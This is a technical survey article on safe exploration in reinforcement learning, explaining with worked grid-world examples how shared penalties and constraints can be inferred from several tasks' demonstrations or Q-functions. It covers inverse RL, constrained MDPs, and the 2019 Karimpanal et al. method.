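# Shared penalties learned from several tasks for safer exploration in reinforcement learning

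## Rewards, demonstrations and the danger of exploring

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. After each step it receives a number rating the result, so nobody has to tell it how to do the job. But it also learns which actions are harmful by taking them, and if it starts from nothing on each new job, it repeats the same harmful actions every time. Since the 2010s, researchers have tried to prevent this by identifying what competent behaviour avoids across several jobs in one environment, then penalising or prohibiting it when the agent learns the next job.

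### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. It is called "Markov" because these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier in the history. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which later rewards count for less, and the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return. A task is a goal defined by its own reward function. Different tasks in the same maze or kitchen share states, actions and usually dynamics.

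In a simple example, an agent starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid of cells with walls around it, and the goal is in the top right corner, two moves away. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Moving into a wall leaves it where it was and gives a reward of −1. Entering the goal cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (a single run at the task), and every other move gives −0.1. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) uses the same rewards on a 21-by-24 grid, with γ = 0.95.

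The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. From the cell next to the goal, the move into the goal is worth 1. From the top left corner, moving right is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.85. Moving down puts the agent three moves from the goal and is worth 0.57. Moving up hits the wall and leaves the agent in the corner, so it is worth −1 + 0.95 × 0.85 = −0.19. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus that of the best action in the same state, so it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

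| Move from the top left corner | Q (goal top right) | Advantage | Q (goal bottom left) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.85 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.28 |
| Down | 0.57 | −0.28 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Up, into the wall | −0.19 | −1.04 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Left, into the wall | −0.19 | −1.04 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

When the goal moves to the bottom left corner, "right" and "down" trade places. The two wall moves stay as bad as they were.

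### Why a new goal means new collisions

An agent at the start of training has none of these numbers. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small learning rate. If all entries start at zero and α is 0.05, the first collision in the corner lowers the entry for that move to −0.05. Before the collision, that entry was zero, like the entry for every other untried move, so the agent had no reason to avoid the wall.

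The agent must also keep trying moves that look poor, because early estimates are often wrong. In epsilon-greedy exploration, the simplest scheme, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and picks any action at random with probability ε. Karimpanal and colleagues note that if U of the |A| actions in a state are unsafe, the agent takes an unsafe exploratory action with probability εU/|A|. Two of the four moves in the corner hit a wall. With ε = 1, a common setting at the start of training, the agent has an even chance of a collision on each move from that cell. With ε = 0.1, the chance of a random collision is still one in twenty, no matter how well the agent has learned to avoid the wall, because random actions don't depend on the estimates.

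With the goal in the top right corner, the room has ten moves that run into a wall, and the agent has to make each of them to learn its value. With the goal in the bottom left, there are also ten, and eight are the same as before. An agent that begins the second task with an empty table has to repeat those eight collisions. Keeping the old table doesn't solve the problem, because a Q-value reflects both whether a move hits a wall and whether it leads towards the goal. The old table would rate moving down from the top left corner as a mistake, although this is now the best move. A neural network in place of the table can generalise from one stretch of wall to another, but it still needs some collisions to learn from.

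Safe exploration is the problem of limiting the harm an agent does while it learns. A collision in a simulator does no real damage. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) expected that simulators would fall short for problems such as human–AI interaction and that training would move into the real world, where a robot should not injure people while learning to work beside them.

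### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An agent can avoid some collisions by learning from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a competent agent or person carrying out a task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to infer a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so.

The trouble is that many reward functions pass this test. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and described the full set of rewards that fit. Write R for the reward of each state, P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrated policy, and P_a for the matrix when the agent takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

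(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the demonstrated policy, so the condition requires the demonstrator's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Setting R to zero everywhere satisfies the condition for any behaviour, because every state then has a value of zero.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated three causes of the ambiguity. First, a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Second, rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount to every state, changes no decision. Third, the observed behaviour may be too limited to distinguish between two substantively different explanations. If an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to cell x, perhaps only x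 is rewarding, or perhaps a cell y on the way has a smaller reward. More data can reduce only the third kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh changed the maze's walls and observed the same simulated agent again, which narrowed the set of candidate rewards, though no number of such experiments could rule out a reward of zero everywhere. With data from a single 10 × 10 maze, their best estimate was still wrong about some cell's reward by more than 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

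The reward remains ambiguous even when the demonstrator's behaviour is known exactly. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) considered an observer who knows the probability of every action in every state, for a demonstrator who favours good actions but sometimes takes each of the others. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. For nine cells and four moves, that is 27 equations for 36 unknowns. They showed that observing behaviour for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

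*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this ambiguity is harmless if all the plausible rewards lead to the same outcome. They often do when the agent only has to copy a demonstrated route, but carrying a reward over to a new task is harder. Suppose a person walks along the top row of the small room to the goal in the top right. A reward for reaching the goal explains the walk, and so does the same reward plus a heavy penalty for stepping on the middle row. If the goal then moves to the bottom left, an agent that learned the second reward has to incur the penalty to reach it.

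IRL algorithms therefore add a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes favoring rewards that make unobserved actions suboptimal, then picking the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known or assumed to be much worse. The first rule assumes that actions nobody demonstrated are worse, which can lead a method meant to find prohibitions to forbid all of them.

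### Constraints and penalties

A prohibition can be expressed mathematically as a penalty or as a constraint. With a penalty, the agent maximises r − λc, where r is the reward, c is a cost (say, 1 for each broken plate) and λ is the penalty weight. With constraints, the problem becomes a constrained Markov decision process, which has a reward r, costs c₁, …, c_k and limits d₁, …, d_k. The agent seeks the highest expected return among policies whose expected total for each cost cᵢ is at most dᵢ, so a high return cannot make up for exceeding a limit.

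Ray and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring constraints. First, nobody can work out the right penalty weight from a safety requirement before running the algorithm. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Second, a fixed weight doesn't address the need for safety throughout training, even when the final policy is safe.

The small room illustrates the first point. Suppose the centre cell is slippery, entering it has a cost of 1, and the agent must cross from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right. Going straight through is worth 0.85 − λ, while going round takes four moves and is worth 0.57. The agent therefore avoids the slippery cell only if λ exceeds 0.28. The requirement "keep off" doesn't give this threshold, which has to be calculated by solving the task. If the goal is in a corner, there is always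 an equally short way round, so any λ above zero is enough.

Constrained algorithms commonly adjust the penalty weight λ during training. After each round they set λ to λ + η(J − d), or to zero if the result is negative, where J is the policy's current expected cost, d is the limit and η is a step size. The weight grows while the expected cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. The constraint gives the agent no reason to reduce cost further once it is below the limit, whereas a fixed penalty still lowers the agent's reward for every unit of cost.

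Penalties and constraints also differ in a way that no choice of weight removes. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness, while a constrained one may have only randomised optimal policies. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to argue against IRL. For example, a delivery robot might have a fast route with reward 1 and cost 1, a slow route with reward 0 and cost 0, and a limit of 0.5 on expected cost. The best permitted policy takes the fast route half the time. Under a penalty with weight λ, the robot always takes the fast route if λ is below 1 and the slow route if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, all mixtures of the two routes are equally good, including those that exceed the limit.

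### What every chore avoids

Even with constraints, someone still has to write the cost function, and the rules that matter most in daily life are often ones nobody thinks to write down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend in your kitchen who, asked to make toast or clean the dishes, will not break your plates, even though you never mentioned them. The same rule applies whatever the chore, and a household robot would need some way to acquire it.

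The first idea is to compare the demonstrator with an agent that pursues only the task's reward. If the quickest way to clear a table is to sweep everything into the sink, and the person carries the plates one by one, the unused shortcut is probably forbidden. With only one task, this comparison can forbid too much. A person making toast breaks no plates, but also doesn't turn on the tap or open the dishwasher, so a method that learns only from toast-making can end up forbidding all three. Demonstrations of dishwashing show that the tap and the dishwasher are allowed. No plates are broken in either task, which is better evidence of a shared rule than the unused tap, since making toast didn't require it.

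The same reasoning applies to the table of advantages above, where only the two wall moves are bad for both goals. Karimpanal and colleagues start from solved Q-functions of this kind and build a penalty from actions that score badly on the known tasks. Kim and colleagues start from demonstrations, with each task's reward known, and learn one constraint for all the tasks together. The known tasks are the ones a method uses to derive its penalty or constraint, and the new task is the one where the agent later applies it.

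If demonstrators avoid a state or action in every task, that is evidence that it is unsafe, but the evidence can mislead. A person who starts in the top left corner of the room and takes the shortest path to either of the two goals never enters the bottom right corner, even though it is safe. A penalty on that corner would be a false positive, a safe action or state marked as unsafe, and a third task with its goal there would reveal the error. The learned penalty can also miss a real hazard that lies far from every known task, because the demonstrations contain little evidence of it.

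Still, there is some reason to expect prohibitions to transfer between tasks better than goals do. Ray and colleagues conjectured this, observing that a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, while a penalty for striking a human applies to both. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example from driving. People follow different routes but keep their distance and stay in lane, and a car that has learned these rules from examples of left and right turns might apply them when driving straight on.

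### Harm while learning and harm afterwards

"Safer" can describe the finished policy or everything the agent does while learning it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring safety during learning. Its example is a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

Suppose two kitchen robots each train for 1,000 episodes. One breaks 50 plates in each of the first 100 episodes and none after that. The other breaks one plate in every episode. By the end of training, the first robot has broken 5,000 plates and the second 1,000, but only the first has learned not to break them. The first result is clearly better if the training takes place in a simulator, but in a real kitchen the answer depends on how long the robot will be used after training.

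Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the return and expected cost of the final policy, along with the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. For the two robots, the cost rates are 0.005 and 0.001. They acknowledged that averaging over a very long run can hide a bad beginning, and that a run that swings between safe and unsafe behaviour can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

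Their own experiments show that a method can reduce harm at the end of training much more than harm during training. Across 18 Safety Gym environments, they compared PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a version that adjusts a penalty weight as described above. By the end of training, the constrained version's excess over the cost limit was 2.6% of PPO's, but its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5% of PPO's. Part of that gap arises because the cost rate also counts costs within the limit. The constrained version's return was also lower, at 24% of PPO's.

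A penalty in place before the first step of a new task could prevent early collisions, unlike a weight that starts low and rises after violations. Testing this requires counting harm during training, and research on shared penalties does not always include that count. Karimpanal and colleagues plot collisions over the course of training, whereas Kim and colleagues compare the trained policies with the expert's.

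## 2011–2020: inferring what several tasks have in common

Early work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed one demonstrator with one goal. But a driver may drive calmly to the shop one day and rush to a meeting the next, and no single reward explains both trips well. Researchers first inferred a separate reward for each goal. Later they looked for a part that all the rewards share, and some treated that part as a prohibition.

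### One reward per task

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) presents an algorithm that learns from demonstrations without labels for the goal behind each one. The algorithm starts with random rewards for a chosen number of goals. It then alternates between computing the probability that each demonstration came from each goal and refitting each goal's reward, giving more weight to the demonstrations that probably belong to that goal.

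They tried this on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles, using five demonstrations from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The algorithm looked for five goals but found two distinct policies, which matched the two experts. In a highway simulator, a person imitated four kinds of driver, from one who avoided collisions and stayed on the road to one who hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. Given a new demonstration, the algorithm earned more reward by using these clusters than by learning from the new demonstration alone or from all the data combined.

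The puddle grid also shows how easily such methods can infer a rule that may not exist. Given a single path that missed the puddles, the algorithm assigned puddles a lower reward than dry ground because this made the observed path more probable. But as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues acknowledged, the path was one of many shortest paths, so the expert might not have cared about puddles.

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, used a statistical model that does not fix the number of groups in advance. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, kept a separate reward for each task but assumed that all the rewards came from one unknown distribution. They estimated the distribution together with the rewards, so a demonstration of one task also shifts the estimates for the others.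 With a fixed total of ten demonstrations, their method's advantage over imitating the demonstrator grew as the number of tasks rose from one to ten. In another test, on randomly generated problems, their method improved as tasks were added, while a model that assumed one shared reward slowly got worse.

### Pulling the rewards together

The clustering methods save data only by sharing it within a cluster. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) pointed out that two tasks with slightly different rewards end up in different clusters, so neither benefits from the other's data. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's approach shares information between different rewards, but it becomes intractable even for moderately sized problems.

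Gleave and Habryka started from a cheaper algorithm, which models the demonstrator as choosing better actions with exponentially higher probability. If θᵢ is the list of reward weights for task i and θ̄ is the average over all tasks, their method chooses θᵢ to maximise

Σⱼ log P(τᵢⱼ | θᵢ) − (κ/2)‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

The sum measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations τᵢⱼ of task i. The other term pulls the reward towards the average, and κ sets how strongly. When a task has few demonstrations, the average largely determines its reward.

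The experiment used a 9 × 9 grid with dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Reward A makes silver desirable and gold neutral, B does the reverse, and A+B makes both desirable. Dirt, grass and lava have the same values in all three. The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations for two of the rewards and between 1 and 100 for the third. It had to learn a reward for every cell separately, without knowing which cells contained the same material. Two demonstrations of the third task were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and one was enough in the best run. The single-task version needed at least 50 even in its best run, and after 100 its total reward was still negative in several runs.

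However, the average reward includes the other tasks' goals as well as the aversion to lava, so it is not a shared prohibition. With no demonstrations of the third task, every method failed when that task was A or B. This is unsurprising, since B and A+B both favour gold, and their average would lead an agent with reward A to pursue gold, which its own reward doesn't favour.

The method also failed to carry over to continuous control. Gleave and Habryka replaced the table of cell rewards with a neural network and looked for initial weights that could adapt quickly to a new task. They tested this on a simulated car in a valley between two hills, with a flag on each. One flag gave a reward of 100 and the other a penalty of 100. When the good flag was always on the same side, the multi-task and single-task methods both came close to the best possible return. When it changed sides between episodes,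 the underlying single-task algorithm couldn't reliably find a good solution even from 100 demonstrations, and the multi-task version built on it failed too. Gleave and Habryka attributed this to the expert having two quite different kinds of good trajectory. In addition, a new policy trained on a learned reward usually failed, even when the policy learned alongside that reward had done well. This is a serious problem for transfer, because a shared penalty has to work for agents other than the one it was learned with.

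### A known goal and an unknown remainder

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly separated the shared part of the reward from the goals of each task. In each task, a person acts to maximise θ* + R. The task reward R is known and changes between tasks, and the dynamics may change too. The unknown θ* is the same in every task and represents concerns such as safety, health and moral or legal principles. For a self-driving car, R might reward successful parallel parking, while θ* covers the courtesy of not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

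The interaction runs in rounds:

1. A new task arrives, and the agent proposes a policy for it.
2. The person compares the policy's value under θ* + R with the best possible value. If the shortfall is no more than a tolerance ε, nothing else happens.
3. If the shortfall is larger, the round counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the optimal behaviour.

The agent keeps a set of candidates for θ* in the shape of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each unknown reward, and acts as if the candidate at the centre were correct. After a mistake, it knows that the true θ* favours the demonstrated behaviour over its own proposal by more than the centre does. This rules out every candidate on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards that half and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown rewards, each mistake shrinks the volume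 at least by a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))), while a small region around θ* always survives. The volume therefore can't shrink forever, and the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

which is of order d² log(d/ε). In the three-by-three room from the previous section, fixing the reward of one cell at zero leaves eight unknowns. With rewards between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows up to 680 mistakes. A better algorithm could lower this number only so far, because a hostile choice of tasks can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes of order d log(1/ε).

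How dangerous a mistake is depends on when the person steps in. In the basic protocol, the person judges a proposed policy, so in principle a bad policy never has to run. Amin and colleagues also analysed a more practical version in which the person objects to individual actions only after the agent has taken them.

An agent can also make few mistakes without learning θ*. If the same task keeps coming back, it can copy the first demonstration each time without finding out why the person behaved that way. The agent needs some control over the tasks to identify θ*.

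If the agent can design the tasks freely, it can build an environment where the person, in each state, either stays or leaves for a reference state worth zero, and set a task reward for staying. If the person stays, θ* plus the task reward is at least zero in that state. If the person leaves, it is at most zero. Say a slippery cell has a true value of −0.6. The person leaves with task rewards of 0 and 0.5 and stays with 0.75 and 0.625, so after four demonstrations the agent knows the value is between −0.625 and −0.5. The agent can run this binary search on all states at once, so the number of demonstrations needed for precision ε is of order log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. But the agent learns how bad the slippery cell is only by offering enough reward for the person to stay on it, which makes the method a poor fit for serious hazards.

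If the agent can set the task rewards but can't change the environment, it may still identify θ*, provided its possible policies differ enough in which states they visit. If its actions don't affect which states it visits, every policy is equally good and the agent can learn nothing about θ* from demonstrations.

### Cheaper paths that nobody took

A large enough task reward can always outweigh a shared reward. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, argued that a car "absolutely must avoid collision", and they set out to learn a prohibition that holds in every task. They also objected that with a penalty, it is unclear whether a demonstrator took a detour to avoid the penalty or to do better on the task. That objection is weaker against Amin and colleagues, who also assume the task reward is known.

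The method needs demonstrations from one or more tasks, along with each task's cost function, start and goal, and the dynamics. It assumes the demonstrators are safe and, in the basic version, that they complete each task at the lowest cost the rules allow. Any path from start to goal with a lower cost than the demonstrated one must therefore break an unknown rule somewhere.

The algorithm first finds such paths. It starts from one that does better than the demonstration on the task's objective, then moves a random distance in a random direction through the space of paths, staying among those that are physically possible and still do better than the demonstration. It repeats this many times to get a varied sample.

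Knowing that a long path contains a hazard somewhere is weak evidence about any particular place on it. The algorithm therefore changes only short stretches of a demonstration. If moving a single point improves the path on the task's objective, its new position must be unsafe, because the demonstrator has already shown that all the other points are safe.

The second step divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, then looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

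- Along every demonstration, the sum of O(z) is 0.
- Along every cheaper path, the sum of O(z) is at least 1.

The program usually has many solutions. To find out which cells are certainly unsafe, the algorithm sets one cell at a time to safe and tries to solve it again. If no solution remains, the cell must be unsafe.

A small example shows why several tasks help. The three-by-three room now has a fourth column, and each move earns a reward of −1. In the first task, a person starts at the left end of the middle row and has to reach the right end. The direct route takes three moves, through the second and third cells of the row. The person instead goes up, along the top row and down again, which takes five. The direct route is the only shorter one, so at least one of the two cells is unsafe, but the person's route doesn't show which.

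In the second task, the person starts at the top of the second column and has to reach the bottom. They walk straight down through one of the two suspect cells, so that cell is safe and the other must be unsafe.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Middle row | Safe | Suspect, then safe | Suspect, then unsafe | Safe |
| Bottom row | Unknown | Unknown, then safe | Unknown | Unknown |

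Before any demonstration, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of unsafe cells. After the first task, 48 remain, and after the second, 8. These 8 differ only in three cells in the bottom row. No demonstration enters those cells or takes a detour to avoid them, so the method doesn't mark them as unsafe.

Chou and colleagues did a similar count on a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. After four demonstrations, 256 sets of unsafe cells were consistent with the visited cells alone. Three remained after excluding the sets that would have made a path better than the demonstrated one safe. More demonstrations would not have settled the last two uncertain cells, because no task has a better path that goes through just one of them.

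### What cheaper paths can't show

The method can prove that a point on a path is unsafe only if all the other points are known to be safe, including those immediately before and after it. Chou and colleagues proved that if the agent moves at most a distance Δx per step, the method can identify unsafe points only within Δx of the unsafe region's edge, so the interior stays uncertain. This would not matter much if the method recovered all of that outer layer, since an agent coming from outside has to land there first.

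Demonstrations often reveal only part of the shared penalty. When the demonstrator minimizes path length, a straight path has no shorter alternative, so walking along the straight side of an obstacle reveals little about it. The same problem arises when a vehicle's dynamics allow only one path from start to goal, because there are no other paths to compare.

The argument also depends on how good the demonstrator is. If a demonstration's cost may be up to a fraction δ above the minimum, a path with a slightly lower cost could be safe. The method can then use only paths whose cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ, which may leave very little to learn from. In an experiment where people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees, Chou and colleagues treated paths with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe and gave the rest a probability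 of being unsafe. The error was the highest in any of their experiments.

Finally, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten divisions along each of six dimensions already give a million cells.

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaced the cells with shapes such as boxes, so the unknowns are the positions of the sides. Every demonstrated point must lie outside the unsafe shape, and every path that scores better on the task than a demonstrated one must have at least one point inside it. A point counts as certainly unsafe if every shape that fits the data contains it, and as certainly safe if none does. The method can therefore classify places that no path has visited.

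In one test, a seven-jointed robot arm had to keep its hand within limits on position and tilt, as it might when carrying a cup without spilling it. The method recovered the six-dimensional safe region almost exactly from seven computer-generated demonstrations. Two were enough to recover limits on how fast a simulated quadrotor could rotate. These demonstrations were chosen to be informative, and in a simpler two-dimensional example the method needed more demonstrations when they were random.

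The guarantees also depend on the shape chosen to represent the unsafe region. If the true region consists of boxes and the method allows for enough of them, everything it marks as certain is correct. With too few boxes, it can mark safe places as unsafe or the reverse. It is impossible to tell from the data how many boxes are enough, because part of the region may lie where it affected no demonstration.

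### The most likely prohibitions

Chou and colleagues mark a place as unsafe only when the data cannot be explained any other way. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Scobee and Sastry instead look for the prohibitions that make the demonstrations most probable. Their method works on a single task with a known reward, and *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on it.

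The method assumes that the demonstrator follows path ξ with probability e^R(ξ)/Z, where R(ξ) is the path's total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted paths. Forbidding a state or action removes paths from this sum, which lowers Z and raises the probability of every path still permitted. The best set of prohibitions therefore eliminates the paths with the greatest total probability without eliminating any demonstration.

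Taken literally, this rule forbids everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry pointed out that if any set of state–action pairs can be forbidden, the best set always includes every pair missing from the demonstrations.

The room with four columns shows how this happens. Each move has a reward of −1 and, for simplicity, the first task has only three routes: the direct one, one along the top and one along the bottom. Without prohibitions, the model gives the direct route a probability of 0.79 and each detour about 0.11. The person took the top route. Forbidding either suspect cell in the middle row raises the top route's probability to 0.5, which is a sensible inference. Forbidding a cell in the bottom row as well raises it to 1. But the two detours are equally long and the person had to pick one, so their choice is no evidence that the other is forbidden. The method of Chou and colleagues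 therefore draws no conclusion about the bottom row.

One remedy is to penalize each additional prohibition, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents Scobee and Sastry's method this way. They considered such a penalty but worried that there would be too many combinations to search. Their algorithm instead adds one prohibition at a time, each on a single state, action or feature of the environment. It picks the one that eliminates the most remaining probability and stops when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. They proved that after i steps the algorithm eliminates at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i prohibitions would eliminate, which is 75% for two and never less than 63%.

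The guarantee covers how well the prohibitions explain the behaviour, but not whether they are real. Scobee and Sastry settled on a threshold of 0.1 for the reduction in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. In the example with three routes and one demonstration, forbidding the bottom row reduces the divergence by log 2, or 0.69, so the algorithm would accept this false positive.

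Their experiments show the same weakness. On a 9 × 9 grid, with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred rules could fit the behaviour closely even though many of them were false. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected only correct rules but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so an agent would hardly ever have made that move anyway. They also learned a reward from people crossing an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also wrongly inferred that three other squares were forbidden.

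More demonstrations of the same task remove this false positive only if somebody happens to take the bottom route. A second task can make somebody take it, and Kim and colleagues relied on this in 2023. The algorithm never forbids what a demonstrator has done, so one careless person cutting across the obstacle would be enough to make it allow the squares they stepped on.

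## 2019: building a penalty from actions that the known tasks rate badly

Karimpanal and colleagues start from the Q-functions of tasks that an agent has already solved. These Q-functions include values for actions that a competent agent never takes, so the method can check directly whether an action is bad in all the known tasks. Chou and colleagues, as well as Scobee and Sastry, instead looked for prohibitions by comparing demonstrations with routes that nobody took.

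However, the agent has to solve those tasks first, and it causes collisions while learning them. The method also can't use demonstrations directly. IRL would first have to infer rewards from them, and the agent would then have to compute a Q-function for each reward.

Sherstov and Stone (2005) had already used a solved task to narrow an agent's choices in *Improving Action Selection in MDP's via Knowledge Transfer*. To speed up learning when there are many actions, they took the actions that appear in a near-optimal solution to one task and offered the agent only those in the next. The agent had the same reduced set of actions in every state. In the three-by-three room, the shortest paths to the top right corner use only "up" and "right", so an agent limited to these two moves could never reach a goal in the bottom left. Karimpanal and colleagues judge each action separately in each state,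 and they use several tasks.

### From Q-functions to a penalty

Write Qᵢ for the optimal Q-function of known task i, and Vᵢ(s) for its best value in state s, that is, max Qᵢ(s, ·). There are N known tasks, and N must be at least 2. Each time the agent takes an action a in state s and arrives in s′, the method makes these calculations:

1. For each task, it divides the advantage of the action by the best value and drops the sign: wᵢ = |(Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)) / Vᵢ(s)|. Karimpanal and colleagues call this the scaled undesirability.
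2. It turns the N numbers into weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function: pᵢ = e^wᵢ / Σⱼ e^wⱼ. Tasks that rate the action worse get more weight.
3. It computes the normalised entropy of the weights, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N. This is 1 if all the tasks give the same rating and close to 0 if one task has nearly all the weight.
4. It multiplies H by the mean of the wᵢ to get the agreement score. If the score exceeds a threshold t, the method selects the action in that state for a penalty.
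5. For a selected action, it recovers the reward that each task gave for this step: rᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a) − γVᵢ(s′).
6. The penalty is the weighted sum r_P = Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ, capped at 1 in absolute size. For every action that the method didn't select, r_P is 0.

The formula in step 5 comes from the definition of the Q-function. If an action's outcome is certain, its optimal Q-value is the immediate reward plus γ times the best value of the next state, so subtracting the second term leaves the reward.

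The agent then learns a prior Q-function, Q_P, with the ordinary Q-learning update, using r_P in place of the task's reward. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning the agent can learn values for one goal from actions it chose for another. It can therefore train Q_P on the steps it takes while learning a new task, provided these steps cover enough of the states and actions. The computation for each step grows with the number of known tasks and actions but not with the number of states. During exploration, the agent usually replaces a proposed action whose prior value is below the average for that state. Doan, Le and Ta (2025) point out in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* that this rule treats at least one action as unsafe in almost every state.

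For many states and actions, Q_P equals the penalty. If all penalties are negative and every state has at least one action without a penalty, the agent can avoid all future penalties, so the best prior value in every state is zero and Q_P(s, a) = r_P(s, a). Training makes a difference only where a penalty has become unavoidable. For example, if every action in a dead end has a penalty of −1 and the agent can avoid penalties afterwards, moving into the dead end has a prior value of −0.95, even though the move itself has no penalty.

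### A collision with a wall

Suppose a cell has a wall on one side, and its best values in four known tasks are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. With the rewards and discount factor of the 2019 grid, hitting the wall has a Q-value of −1 + 0.95V, where V is the cell's best value in a given task. The advantage of this action is −1 − 0.05V, and w is 1/V + 0.05.

| Best value | Q-value of the collision | Advantage | w | Weight |
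|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.24 | −1.04 | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | −0.43 | −1.03 | 1.72 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.525 | −1.025 | 2.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | −0.62 | −1.02 | 2.55 | 0.43 |

The mean of w is 1.90 and the normalised entropy is 0.93, so the agreement score is about 1.76. This is well above the threshold of 0.35 that Karimpanal and colleagues used on this grid, so the method selects the collision. In the first task, the recovered reward is −0.24 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −1. The other three tasks also give exactly −1, so the penalty is −1 whatever the weights are.

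The result is right, but the middle of the calculation is odd. The four advantages are nearly identical because a collision reduces the return by about the same amount wherever the agent is going. Dividing by the best value makes them look different, so the last w is almost twice the first.

Karimpanal and colleagues introduced the division to bring the ratings down to 1 or less, but all four exceed 1. They also derived a maximum for w, to help users choose t. They argued that w is greatest when the action's Q-value is as low as possible and the best value is as high as possible, which gives |r_min − r_max| / r_max, where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards. For this grid, the maximum would be 2, but the ratings from two of the four tasks exceed it. The derivation is wrong because a higher best value makes w smaller when the action's Q-value is negative. The largest ratings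 therefore occur where the best value is close to zero, and they have no upper limit.

### Cells about nine moves from a goal

Best values close to zero are to be expected on this grid. If moves always have the intended effect, a cell k moves from the goal has a best value of 3 × 0.95^(k−1) − 2. This value is 1 next to the goal, falls towards −2 with distance, and crosses zero between eight and nine moves away. At nine moves, the best value is −0.0097, a collision has a w of about 103, and even an ordinary step in the wrong direction has a w of about 20.

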